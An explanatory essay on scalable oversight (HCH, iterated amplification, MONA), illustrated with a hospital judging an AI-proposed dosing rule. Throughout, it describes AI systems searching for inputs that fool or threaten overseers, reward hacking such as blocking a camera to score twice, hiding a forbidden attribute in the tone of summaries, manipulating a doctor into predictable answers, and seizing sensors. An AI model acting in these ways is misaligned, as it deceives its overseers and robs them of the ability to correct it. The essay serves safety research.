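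A commenter on Christiano's essay about approval-directed agents imagined an extreme case in which a computer with unlimited computing power simulates Hugh, shows him every possible action in detail and takes the one he rates highest. The commenter expected the computer to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Someone replied that a single action leaves less room for this than a long sequence, and that the description would affect the simulated Hugh, but the action itself would not have to be harmful. They conceded, however, that even a crude search will eventually find actions that Hugh misjudges. Ideally, Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals.

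Having the tree judge one given method is safer than searching for the method it would most approve, unless someone has already done that search to find the given method. The hospital could also recreate the search by accident if, each time the tree rejects a rule, the AI system revises it and the hospital resubmits it until the tree approves. If each unsound version has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one of a hundred passes is about 63 percent.

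### An agent that does not hunt for errors

Christiano proposes making the agent's thinking approval-directed as well as its actions. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings. If only his actions were approval-directed, he might do whatever calculation leads to the best-rated action, including a search for actions that Hugh would misjudge. In Christiano's preferred version, which he calls internally approval-directed, Arthur carries out a calculation only because Hugh would rate that step highly. Hugh would presumably object to comparing ten million drafts for their effect on him, so Arthur would not make that comparison or find the draft that would fool Hugh.

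An approval-directed agent cannot check every step for approval. A program that had to ask for Hugh's approval before moving a number in memory would have to move more numbers to find out whether he approved. Christiano replied that goal-directed agents have the same limit. Their smallest steps follow code or rules of thumb that somebody chose because they usually serve the goal, and an approval-directed agent can use rules chosen the same way, because they usually lead to approved behavior. He also admitted that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what users approve of.

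The commenter who imagined the computer with unlimited power also argued that this idea only moves Hugh's errors down a level, since he can misjudge a step of thinking as easily as an action. Hugh surely can, but his errors do less damage when the system isn't searching for them. The hospital would still need a way to confirm that a trained system thinks like this, because a system that searches for errors could produce the same justification as one that doesn't.

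### Questions that could change a copy's goals

An adversarial question is one that would change a copy's goals so much that she stops answering in good faith. Political manifestos have persuaded many people to give up their old goals, so writing can do this. But manifestos are long, and a carefully chosen doctor in a professional frame of mind should resist most of them.

Threats are more worrying. Suppose a copy uses a theorem prover to check a model of the world, and the prover returns an apparently valid proof that something terrible will happen to her unless she gives a certain answer. A levelheaded person who could find no mistake in the proof might give in. Nobody is known to have come across a convincing threat of this kind, but people have considered only a tiny fraction of the arguments that a large tree could examine. Brains did not evolve to be secure against every possible text,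 so some short messages may well have effects that nobody would predict from reading them.

Defenders of HCH who take this problem seriously propose several precautions:

- Written rules could forbid open-ended searches over computer programs, and tell copies to answer "I can't safely explore this" when a question concerns politics or decision theory, the study of how agents should choose.
- Limits on message length could stop a captured copy from passing on whatever captured her.
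- Extra copies could read other copies' work and remove any who seem to have changed sides, at roughly double the cost. Two AI systems could also debate whether a question is too manipulative for a copy to read.

The defenders expect these precautions to keep working as the tree grows, because a deliberate defense directs computing power toward a goal and an accidental hazard does not. This argument is reasonable for accidental hazards, but critics have pointed out that some hazards may be deliberate. A hostile AI system outside the tree could search for a message that looks harmless but causes a copy processing it to write the dangerous question herself. The rule against open-ended searches wouldn't prevent this, because the search would have happened outside the tree.

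The defenders replied that they had pictured a world in which no such adversary yet had access to HCH. That assumption may be acceptable for a research assistant that works in isolation, but a test of approval takes its main input from an AI system whose training may have rewarded it for winning approval.

Excluding whole subjects also has drawbacks. Critics asked whether people would have to give up AI help with moral and social progress, which is hard to separate from politics. They also noted that threats or offers from rivals or possible partners may force us to face questions of decision theory. The defenders were willing to leave politics to a later, better-designed system. They were more worried about excluding decision theory, since designing that system might require it.

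These exclusions prevent many verdicts on dosing rules and also create a new weakness. A competitor who knew about them could get a sound dosing rule refused by making sure the evidence about it raised a forbidden subject.

### Making attacks harder to find

Christiano proposes security amplification, which is meant to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes a system behave badly. If this is hard enough, such inputs may exist without anyone ever finding one.

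Each round of the process has to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack on the doctor. If finding one takes a year of work and each round doubles that, thirty rounds raise it to over a billion years, whereas adding a year per round would raise it to only 31. The doctor must also be fairly secure to begin with, because the method probably cannot make a doctor secure who fails on a good share of random inputs.

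The hope is to break a complicated input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To make this more exact, Christiano imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that she picks question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question that she would pick one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on her, and k⁰ the complexity below which she can't split questions any further. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group may be able to split every dangerous input into safe pieces.

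This only works if the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano assumes that half the time, the person picks her question by first thinking of a larger question and then choosing one of the N subquestions she would ask to answer it. If Q′ is a subquestion of several larger questions Qᵢ, then

μ(Q′) ≥ Σμ(Qᵢ) / 2N

If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32, or 2⁵, so a subquestion has to leave out more than 5 bits of information about the question it came from. For example, "How does kidney disease affect this drug?" could come up when reviewing many rules. If it could come from any of 64 equally likely questions, it is at least twice as likely as each of them, and therefore at least one bit simpler. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and hoped someone would find a better one.

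### Reading a text that no copy sees

Someone still has to split the dangerous input, and reading it might capture her. Christiano's meta-execution is meant to avoid this. As in strong HCH, messages can contain pointers to other messages or copies, but in meta-execution each copy sees only the small part she opens.

The first copy receives a sentence from the justification as "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer to a list she never reads. Other copies each look at a single word and answer questions about it, such as whether it names a drug. Further copies use those answers to build a description such as "the claim that patients in [group] need [amount]", with pointers in place of the details. A copy checking the argument is asked whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and can ask about each part without seeing all three at once. At the lowest level, every reply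 can be a yes or a no.

Christiano tests the idea on an imaginary agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy reads only one word of the input, none of them reads the phrase there. A copy might still write it by chance, so the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would have to create a situation that makes the copies likely to write the phrase anyway, which is probably much harder than sending it to them. If the harmful phrase were as common as "one more", Christiano would give up, since an agent that fragile was not secure enough to begin with.

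Arguments that convince people for bad reasons are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to evaluate them. Christiano counts an argument as persuading the doctor unreasonably if, once she fully understood how she had evaluated it, she would not think it should have persuaded her. She can therefore examine a more abstract account of her reasoning and break down any step that seems suspicious. If a step rests on an intuition she can't break down, she can test the intuition on many variations of the case and treat her reaction as one piece of evidence.

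The worst case is an argument that convinces her at every level of this process. She is convinced by the argument, then by the account of how she judged it, and so on without end, so no number of rounds would protect her. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack. If endorsing an answer means judging it acceptable to rely on after unlimited checking, she would endorse the answer it supports. HCH then correctly defines what she would endorse, even if the rule goes on to harm patients.

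In 2016, Christiano called meta-execution a plausible approach to security amplification. He later added a note saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

### How narrow the messages have to be

If copies receive only very short messages, the hospital can check every possible message in advance. A 20-bit message has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values. Christiano estimated that someone who spends 30 seconds on each question could get through about 200,000 in a working year. At that speed, four or five people could try every 20-bit message on the doctor within about a year and see whether any made her misbehave.

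Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10⁸) questions contained no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He was unsure where between the two the first attacks would appear. The table shows how quickly complete checking becomes impossible. Its figure for 1,000 words is extrapolated from the one for 38.

| What a copy may see | Possible inputs | Person-years to check them all |
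|---|---|---|
| A 20-bit message | 1 million | About 5 |
| Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁸ | About 500 |
| 38 words of typical English | About 10³⁰ | About 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 words of typical English | About 10⁷⁹⁰ | About 5 × 10⁷⁸⁴ |

The limit has to cover everything a copy sees. A copy who receives a 20-bit question and ten 20-bit replies has seen 220 bits, which allows about 10⁶⁶ combinations. A series of individually harmless messages could also be harmful in combination. An early message might only have to make a copy curious enough to ask for the next one.

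### What narrow messages cost

If the doctor can receive only a million different inputs, the hospital can record her response to each one and use the list in place of her. A large enough arrangement of these lists can do anything that HCH can do with narrow messages. Any reason to doubt that the lists could judge a dosing rule is therefore also a reason to doubt that narrow HCH could.

Some abilities would certainly suffer. A translator who has read a lot of French can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. If no copy sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. A doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse may also depend on seeing the whole chart. Christiano accepted such losses, as long as the remaining abilities were enough to reason about anything in principle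 and to learn when to trust outside experts.

Some judgments that seem to need a view of the whole may still be divisible into smaller ones. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what an image shows and a judge may look at only one pixel. One player might say the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend this with claims about the lines that form an ear, and so on down to the pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily.

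For most work, however, people would have to write down a method of reasoning they normally use without thinking about it. This method would have to cover philosophical questions and avoid dangerous ways of splitting a task. For instance, one copy might ask what the hospital wants, and another might ask which action would best achieve it. Each question sounds harmless, but asking both amounts to instructing the tree to maximize a rough model of the hospital's wishes.

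Researchers who have compared wide and narrow messages warn that neither design has the advantages of both. With wide messages, HCH can use the common sense of people who understand what they are reading, but one captured copy can spread an attack to the rest. Narrow messages offer more protection, but the system then follows a procedure that people had to work out beforehand, rather than learning to reason as people do.

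Limiting messages to 20 bits also weakens the claim that the verdict is the doctor's own. The top node at least knows what she is approving when she reads one-page reports, but with 20-bit messages the doctor only answers a million tiny questions, and the verdict depends mostly on the procedure for combining her answers. She is then much closer to the man in the Chinese room, and the verdict's authority rests almost entirely on her endorsement of the procedure.

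### How well AI systems already persuade people

An attack on the doctor could use ordinary AI-written text instead of a magic phrase, if the text is persuasive enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned persuaders at random and did not tell people whether theirs was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

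AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

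The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. A 3,000-page justification contains far more claims than a 14-minute chat, though copies of the doctor could look up the evidence for each one.

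Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed the AI systems to human speed and limited them to messages of human length. The average message fell from 294 words to 55, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This somewhat supports limiting message length, but the restricted systems were still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved ratings by 9.7 points. Because 55 words of typical English is about 140 bits, well above the size Christiano considered unsafe, the result shows little about 20-bit messages.

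The AI's effect on policy positions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated the positions again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about lasting changes of mind, but it doesn't protect HCH, because a copy writes her answer within an hour of reading the message.

These conversations were between strangers and mostly about politics. A doctor checking a drug dose against trial records should be much harder to mislead. But the persuaders were general-purpose models following written instructions. An AI system trained on the doctor's own approvals could learn which arguments persuade her, and therefore all her copies.

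## Whether a trained model keeps the tree's verdicts

Nobody can make 334 copies of the doctor, so a hospital that wants the tree's verdict would have to train an AI model to give it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes doing this through iterated amplification, which alternates between amplification and distillation. In amplification, the doctor answers harder questions by using the current model as an assistant for her subquestions. Distillation trains a new model to reproduce the answers she gives with that help, and the new model becomes her assistant for the next round.

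Let Mₙ be the model after n rounds. M₀ learns to answer as the doctor does alone, M₁ learns to answer as she does when she can consult M₀, and so on:

Mₙ ≈ F(Mₙ₋₁)

As before, F maps the answers she can consult to the answers she would give. If the imitation were perfect, Mₙ would match Tₙ, the tree with n levels below the top node. Three rounds would then be enough to match a four-level tree like the one for the dosing rule.

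Only some kinds of help lead to HCH. If the doctor could ask one assistant only one question, the models would approximate a chain of copies with no branches. If she got extra facts but no assistants, the result would not resemble HCH at all.

Each training example takes one of the doctor's working sessions, which is a reason to keep sessions short. According to *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano gave each simulated person only a day because month-long sessions would produce too few examples. To save more of the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies. This predictor replaces her in most sessions, so the final model is trained mostly on predictions of her work.

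*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the basic method imitative amplification. It considers adding intermittent oversight, in which the person examines the model with the model's own help whenever the training target changes.

The trained model answers immediately, and its internal process need not resemble a tree. It may have learned shortcuts that treat a question as a whole. This saves time but removes the reports that made the tree's refusal easy to check. The doctor could trace that refusal to the 4 trial patients with kidney disease, but she can't do this if the model outputs only "no". She could ask the model for its reasons, but she would have to trust that they came from the same process as the verdict.

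### What it means to keep a verdict

A model keeps the tree's verdict on the dosing rule if it refuses the rule whenever the tree would. It is less obvious what keeping the tree's verdicts should mean in general.

Keeping the tree's verdicts could mean agreeing with the tree on average, over questions like those in the training data. Ordinary training optimizes for this, but a model can have a high average and still fail on the questions that matter most. If the tree would approve 990 routine proposals and refuse ten that use unfamiliar methods, a model that approves everything agrees with the tree 99 percent of the time but is wrong about all ten unfamiliar methods.

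A much stricter standard is worst-case agreement, which means agreement on every question that anyone could ask. Meeting it would be enough, but there are far too many possible questions to test. It is also stricter than the hospital needs, because a wrong answer about a method that nobody proposes does no harm.

The hospital needs the model to agree with the tree on the methods that AI systems actually propose. These are not a random sample, since a system may choose its proposals for their chance of approval. Suppose the tree would refuse every unsound rule, but the model approves one in a thousand. If a system tries its drafts on the model and submits only those that pass, the model and the tree will disagree on every unsound rule the hospital receives.

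Even average agreement is hard to measure, because nobody can run the tree for comparison. The hospital can only check one round at a time, by comparing Mₙ with what the doctor says after consulting Mₙ₋₁. To be 95 percent confident that the model and the doctor disagree less than once in 10,000 questions, the hospital would need about 30,000 comparisons with no disagreements. At an hour each, these would take about 15 years of full-time work.

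### How errors grow from round to round

Let d(n) be the probability that Mₙ gives a different answer from Tₙ, and let e be the training error, the probability that Mₙ fails to reproduce what the doctor would say with Mₙ₋₁. Suppose she asks q subquestions and any wrong reply spoils her answer. Mₙ can then be wrong only if training failed on this question or at least one reply was wrong, so

d(n) ≤ e + q·d(n − 1)

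If e is 0.0001, q is 10 and d(0) equals e, the bound is 0.11 percent after one round, 1.1 percent after two and 11 percent after three. After three rounds, the model stands in for a tree of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes, each of which adds a one in 10,000 chance of a copying error. After a fourth round, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is no longer informative. These errors are in addition to the doctor's own mistakes.

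The prospects are much better if she can cope with one wrong reply. Ten replies contain 45 pairs, so if errors are independent and it takes two wrong replies to spoil her answer,

d(n) ≤ e + 45·d(n − 1)²

We find where this bound settles by solving x = e + 45x². When e is 0.0001, the bound stays within about half a percent of e, however many rounds follow. But if e exceeds 1/180 (about 0.0056), the equation has no solution and the bound grows without limit.

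| Training error e | Bound after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 0.70% | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| 0.6% | 0.93% | 1.3% | 10% | Nowhere |
| 1% | 2.7% | Over 100% | Over 100% | Nowhere |

The row for 0.6 percent is the most worrying because the bound rises slowly at first. If the real error rate followed the bound, the hospital could have ten fairly good rounds and still fail later.

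The second bound assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model gives all ten replies. Without that assumption, each spoiled answer still needs at least two wrong replies. The ten replies contain 10·d(n − 1) errors on average, so at most a fraction 5·d(n − 1) of her answers are spoiled this way. With the original training error of 0.0001, the bound is about 1.6 percent after three rounds and 39 percent after five. Both versions of the two-error bound also assume that one wrong reply doesn't change the questions she asks afterward.

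The first bound doesn't need independence, but all of these bounds assume that the model is as reliable on her subquestions as on the questions it trained on. A model trained mostly on whole proposals might rarely have seen a question about how kidneys clear a drug. Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions have to cover the subquestions too, and that the system's designer would be responsible for ensuring this.

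These figures are upper bounds, and real errors could be much rarer. Many wrong replies won't affect the verdict, and a model trained on many answers may learn the general pattern without learning scattered mistakes. Wrong answers would also be rarer if the model could flag uncertainty. If nine in ten of its training errors became "I can't tell", and the doctor passed such replies up as refusals, the first bound after three rounds would fall to about 1.1 percent for wrong answers, with up to 10 percent more refusals. Refusals would then build up in place of most errors, which is safer for the hospital's patients, though they would miss out on some sound methods.

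### Toy tasks and whole books

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained models on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, each of 64 items points to an item, and the model has to find the item reached by following up to 63 pointers from a starting item. To find the item 40 steps away, the program sends a query for the item 20 steps away, then another for the item 20 steps beyond that.

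Iterated amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split the questions, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training, but it required about twice as much computation per question.

In the pointer task, errors also passed from level to level. The program working with the model was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model alone was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right. The model was in turn less accurate than the assisted program it was learning to imitate. The recurrence describes this pattern, though the losses here were small.

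These tasks had exact answers and a program that always split them correctly, so they are evidence that the training process can work, but not that it would preserve a doctor's judgment. Researchers could also check the results against the correct answers, which the training process never used. In Go, a program can learn from a search that looks further ahead than it can, and wins and losses show whether it is improving. Yudkowsky imagines a Go program that instead learns to immediately reach the conclusions it would reach by thinking longer, with no game results to correct it. If longer thought stops improving its moves, further training won't help. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the person think for as long as she likes, but he expected that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers.

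Book summaries are closer to the dosing tree. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to a whole book. A typical book was split into about 200 passages, with three levels of summaries above them, and the same model wrote the summaries at every level. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, usually without having read the book.

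For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15 percent scored a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than human ones. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than the summarizing task at any single level, because the final summary contained errors from every level.

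Some errors came from missing context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and a model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. People rated each summary only against the text directly below it, so nobody rating a higher level would have caught this. Wu and colleagues thought that letting people consult the original text, as every node in the dosing tree can, might have reduced the buildup of errors.

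They also found that whenever the model changed, it produced different summaries, so the levels above received text unlike anything in their training data. This problem, which the recurrence assumes away, was worse higher in the tree. Training on one small branch worked about as well as training on the whole tree, and the last model they trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it.

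GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Later models can read far more, which should remove many errors caused by missing context but doesn't show whether a model can reproduce a tree's judgment about something nobody understands. Wu and colleagues also still used the tree when they ran the model. They never trained a single model to summarize a whole book directly, so they did not test the last step of distillation.

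### Good predictions of each answer

A model can predict each of the doctor's answers as well as anyone could and still predict a collection of them badly. One analysis of how to approximate HCH starts with several untrusted predictors, at least one of which is right about the person. The system makes a prediction when the credible predictors agree and queries the person when they don't. Under the analysis's assumptions, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of predictors and to 1/ε², where ε is the error allowed in each prediction.

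Suppose two questions each have the answer 0 or 1, and the system knows that exactly one answer is 1 but not which. It reasonably gives each answer a 50 percent chance of being 1. The real answers must sum to 1, but if the system draws the two answers independently, they sum to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter of the time.

This could affect the dosing verdict. If the model can't predict whether the doctor would count a stroke as two bleeds or as four, it might use two in one part of the tree and four in another, while the real doctor would use the same figure throughout. Each reply would be a reasonable guess about her, but the verdict would combine inconsistent opinions.

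Having the predictors forecast sets of answers together doesn't help much. If a predictor is right about each answer but wrong about how the answers relate to each other, no single question will expose the mistake. The system would have to ask the person many questions as a group, which would be impractical for a large tree. The researcher who analyzed this problem essentially gave up on predicting large trees from untrusted advice.

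The same researcher still thought the imperfect version could be useful, as a group of people who each differ slightly from the doctor in ways the system can't yet determine. Christiano agreed, and was also pessimistic about predicting the exact tree. The small differences might add some of the variety that a tree of identical copies lacks. But the hospital could no longer call the result the doctor's own verdict without qualification. The researcher later doubted the starting assumption too, because it requires ideal predictors and real ones have limited computing power. A predictor could concentrate its computing power on the questions that decide which predictors remain credible, displace better predictors, and then mislead the system on other questions.

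### Whether a good property survives every round

Keeping the tree's verdicts is one property that training might pass from each model to the next. A critic who discussed the plan with Christiano doubted that good behavior in general can be passed on this way. In a simplified version of the plan, a human checks that the first model serves people's wishes, and each model then checks the next, more capable one. But a model may behave well only because it lacks the power or the imagination to do anything else, and the next model may have both.

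Christiano replied that an aligned model must behave well and also judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned and able to do the same for the model after it. By definition, this property passes from one model to the next. The critic accepted that but found the property much harder to picture than good behavior, and so harder to confirm in the first model. He expected that any such property would probably fail to carry over, already contain everything we want from an AI system, or be too narrow to be enough. He thought it less likely that the property would work but be needed for only a round or two.

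A commenter answered that the early models need not pursue a fixed goal. They could try to help while uncertain how, and so keep asking people. This willingness to defer could carry over through many rounds before any model had a complete account of what people want. That seems plausible to me, and it is close to what Christiano hopes corrigibility will provide. But the hospital would still need evidence that each model had this attitude.

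With smaller steps, each model is only a little less capable than the one it checks, but there are more steps at which the property could be lost. If the property has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each step, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 steps and about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

A flaw can also be harmless for many rounds of improvement before it becomes serious. Another commenter imagined a system that uses one watt of power at first and ten times as much after each round. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, but it has the same flaw it had at one watt.

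### Near copies and different aims

Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, and he considered this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he asked how quickly that safety disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, which he said depends on how we measure closeness. If the model were exactly like the doctor but five IQ points less intelligent, he would expect it to be nearly as safe. If people merely couldn't tell the model apart from her, they would have no protection against harmful features they couldn't detect. If its outputs were only close to hers by some numerical measure, a clever adversary could probably find small differences that mattered a great deal.

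He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than being more capable than them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that exactly reproduced the doctor's judgment might therefore have to be more capable than she is, which makes it more important to know what else it has learned.

Christiano did not expect perfect imitation or rely on it. He distinguished what training selects for from what the resulting model pursues. Training might select for agreement with the doctor's verdicts but produce a model that aims at whatever answer the training process will mark as correct. The two goals lead to the same answers as long as the records are accurate, but can lead to different answers if the model ever has a chance to change the records.

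The model could have a tiny training error on every question the hospital tried and still be wrong on almost all of the rare questions where its own aim favored a different answer. No average over ordinary test questions would reveal this. The recurrence would give a reassuring figure because the test questions would not resemble the rare ones.

Christiano's remedy has two parts, both of which he calls hard problems. One is the informed overseer, who can see into the model's thinking. The other is to deal with the worst case directly by searching for situations in which the model is especially likely to behave badly, proving that it won't behave badly, or understanding its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

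### Answers that make themselves true

The doctor consults the model before she answers, and a new model learns to predict her answer. This can reward a model for influencing her. For example, the earlier doctor asks three copies of the model and goes with the majority. If the model answers "yes" half the time, nobody can predict her answer better than chance. But if it always gives the same answer, hers is perfectly predictable, even though the model's answer has nothing to do with the dosing rule.

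Whether training favors such answers depends on the training method. A model that learns from a finished set of records can't improve its score by influencing the doctor, because she has already answered. The danger comes when developers reward a model for predicting a doctor while it is advising her, or when they train many versions and keep those whose predictions are most accurate. A model that frightens or flatters her into giving one predictable answer would score very well.

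Training in separate rounds, with a fixed assistant in each, avoids the most direct form of this influence. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran all parts of training at once, but they used a slow-moving average of recent models as the assistant, which seemed to make training more stable. The influence could still build up over many rounds if answers that change the doctor's mind are also easy for the next model to learn. To check for this, the hospital could compare the doctor's answers with and without the model's help on questions where the hospital has reliable evidence of the truth.

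### Approval in place of outcomes

A trained stand-in for the tree could also rate the steps another AI system takes, instead of only giving a verdict on a finished method. The approach that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, shows how such ratings could guide training. In situation s, the system learns to take the action a with the highest value of

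rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA leaves out the rewards from later steps, so the system learns to follow a long plan only when the overseer can see why each step is useful.

In the coding experiment described earlier, MONA training had a lower measured score than ordinary training, but it produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. On loan applications, MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality. Changing an applicant's nationality barely affected the MONA system's performance but sharply reduced the ordinary system's.

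In a third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training over a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. With MONA, it did the intended task, often even when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, though with very noisy forecasts it had to plan a few steps further ahead.

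The results depended on where the approval came from. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model then performed with it. This outcome-based approval brought the cheating back. The system learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy used the hint.

Delegating approval to a more capable predictor carries a related risk. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score without telling the overseer why. A model trained to stand in for the tree could do the same if the hospital asked it whether a rule would produce good results. The hospital should instead ask whether to adopt the rule, and have the doctor judge the reasons. MONA also does not remove a system's incentive to mislead its overseer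 within a single step, so it offers little protection against a persuasive 3,000-page justification.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when a learned model replaces the exact source of approval. His overseer used two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, and the other estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The figures for the other two conditions come from the original experiment's published data.

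| Source of the training signal | Cheating | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did not cheat, but it learned very little of the task. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. With longer training, it might have learned to do the task or to cheat. A hospital that tested a stand-in for the tree this briefly could mistake a model that had learned hardly anything for a cautious one.

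### Oversight that does not depend on the tree

Christiano later pointed out that some plans for oversight don't depend on HCH's judgments being good. He was comparing iterated amplification with recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike was pursuing at OpenAI. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of a more capable system, which then trains on their evaluations. Both approaches split up tasks and train increasingly capable models. But as Christiano described it, the safety of Leike's approach depends on a contest between teams of weaker agents and stronger ones, and on whether attack or defense has the advantage.

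Leike illustrated the question by asking whether a smart AI system could slip deliberately harmful code past a motivated supervisor who has help from an AI system that is about as smart and trained to assist her. In the hospital example, the question is whether the doctor and her assistants could find any serious flaw the AI system hid in the dosing rule. Answering it doesn't require working out what a tree of her copies would have said.

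The assistants could still fail on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can locate. Christiano considered these a large part of why debate and iterated amplification were unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major new ideas. He saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people. Leike also thought they were unlikely to be a major obstacle for some time to using AI for alignment research, the work he cared about most.

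Christiano was more worried than Leike seemed to be about letting AI systems judge each other's actions by their consequences. If overseers reward good results, a system may eventually do best by seizing control of the sensors or computers that record those results. He preferred to have overseers judge proposals before anyone acts on them. But the AI system may know things about the consequences that its overseers don't, so they will turn down some good proposals. He expected people to use the two methods together and adjust the balance as they gathered evidence about what was safe.

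The hospital could measure part of this contest by having a capable model plant flaws in the justifications for rules the hospital already trusts, then counting how many the doctor and her assistants find. The hospital would know which justifications contained planted flaws, whereas it can never look up an ideal tree's verdict. The test would not cover any kind of flaw that the model did not think of or chose not to plant.
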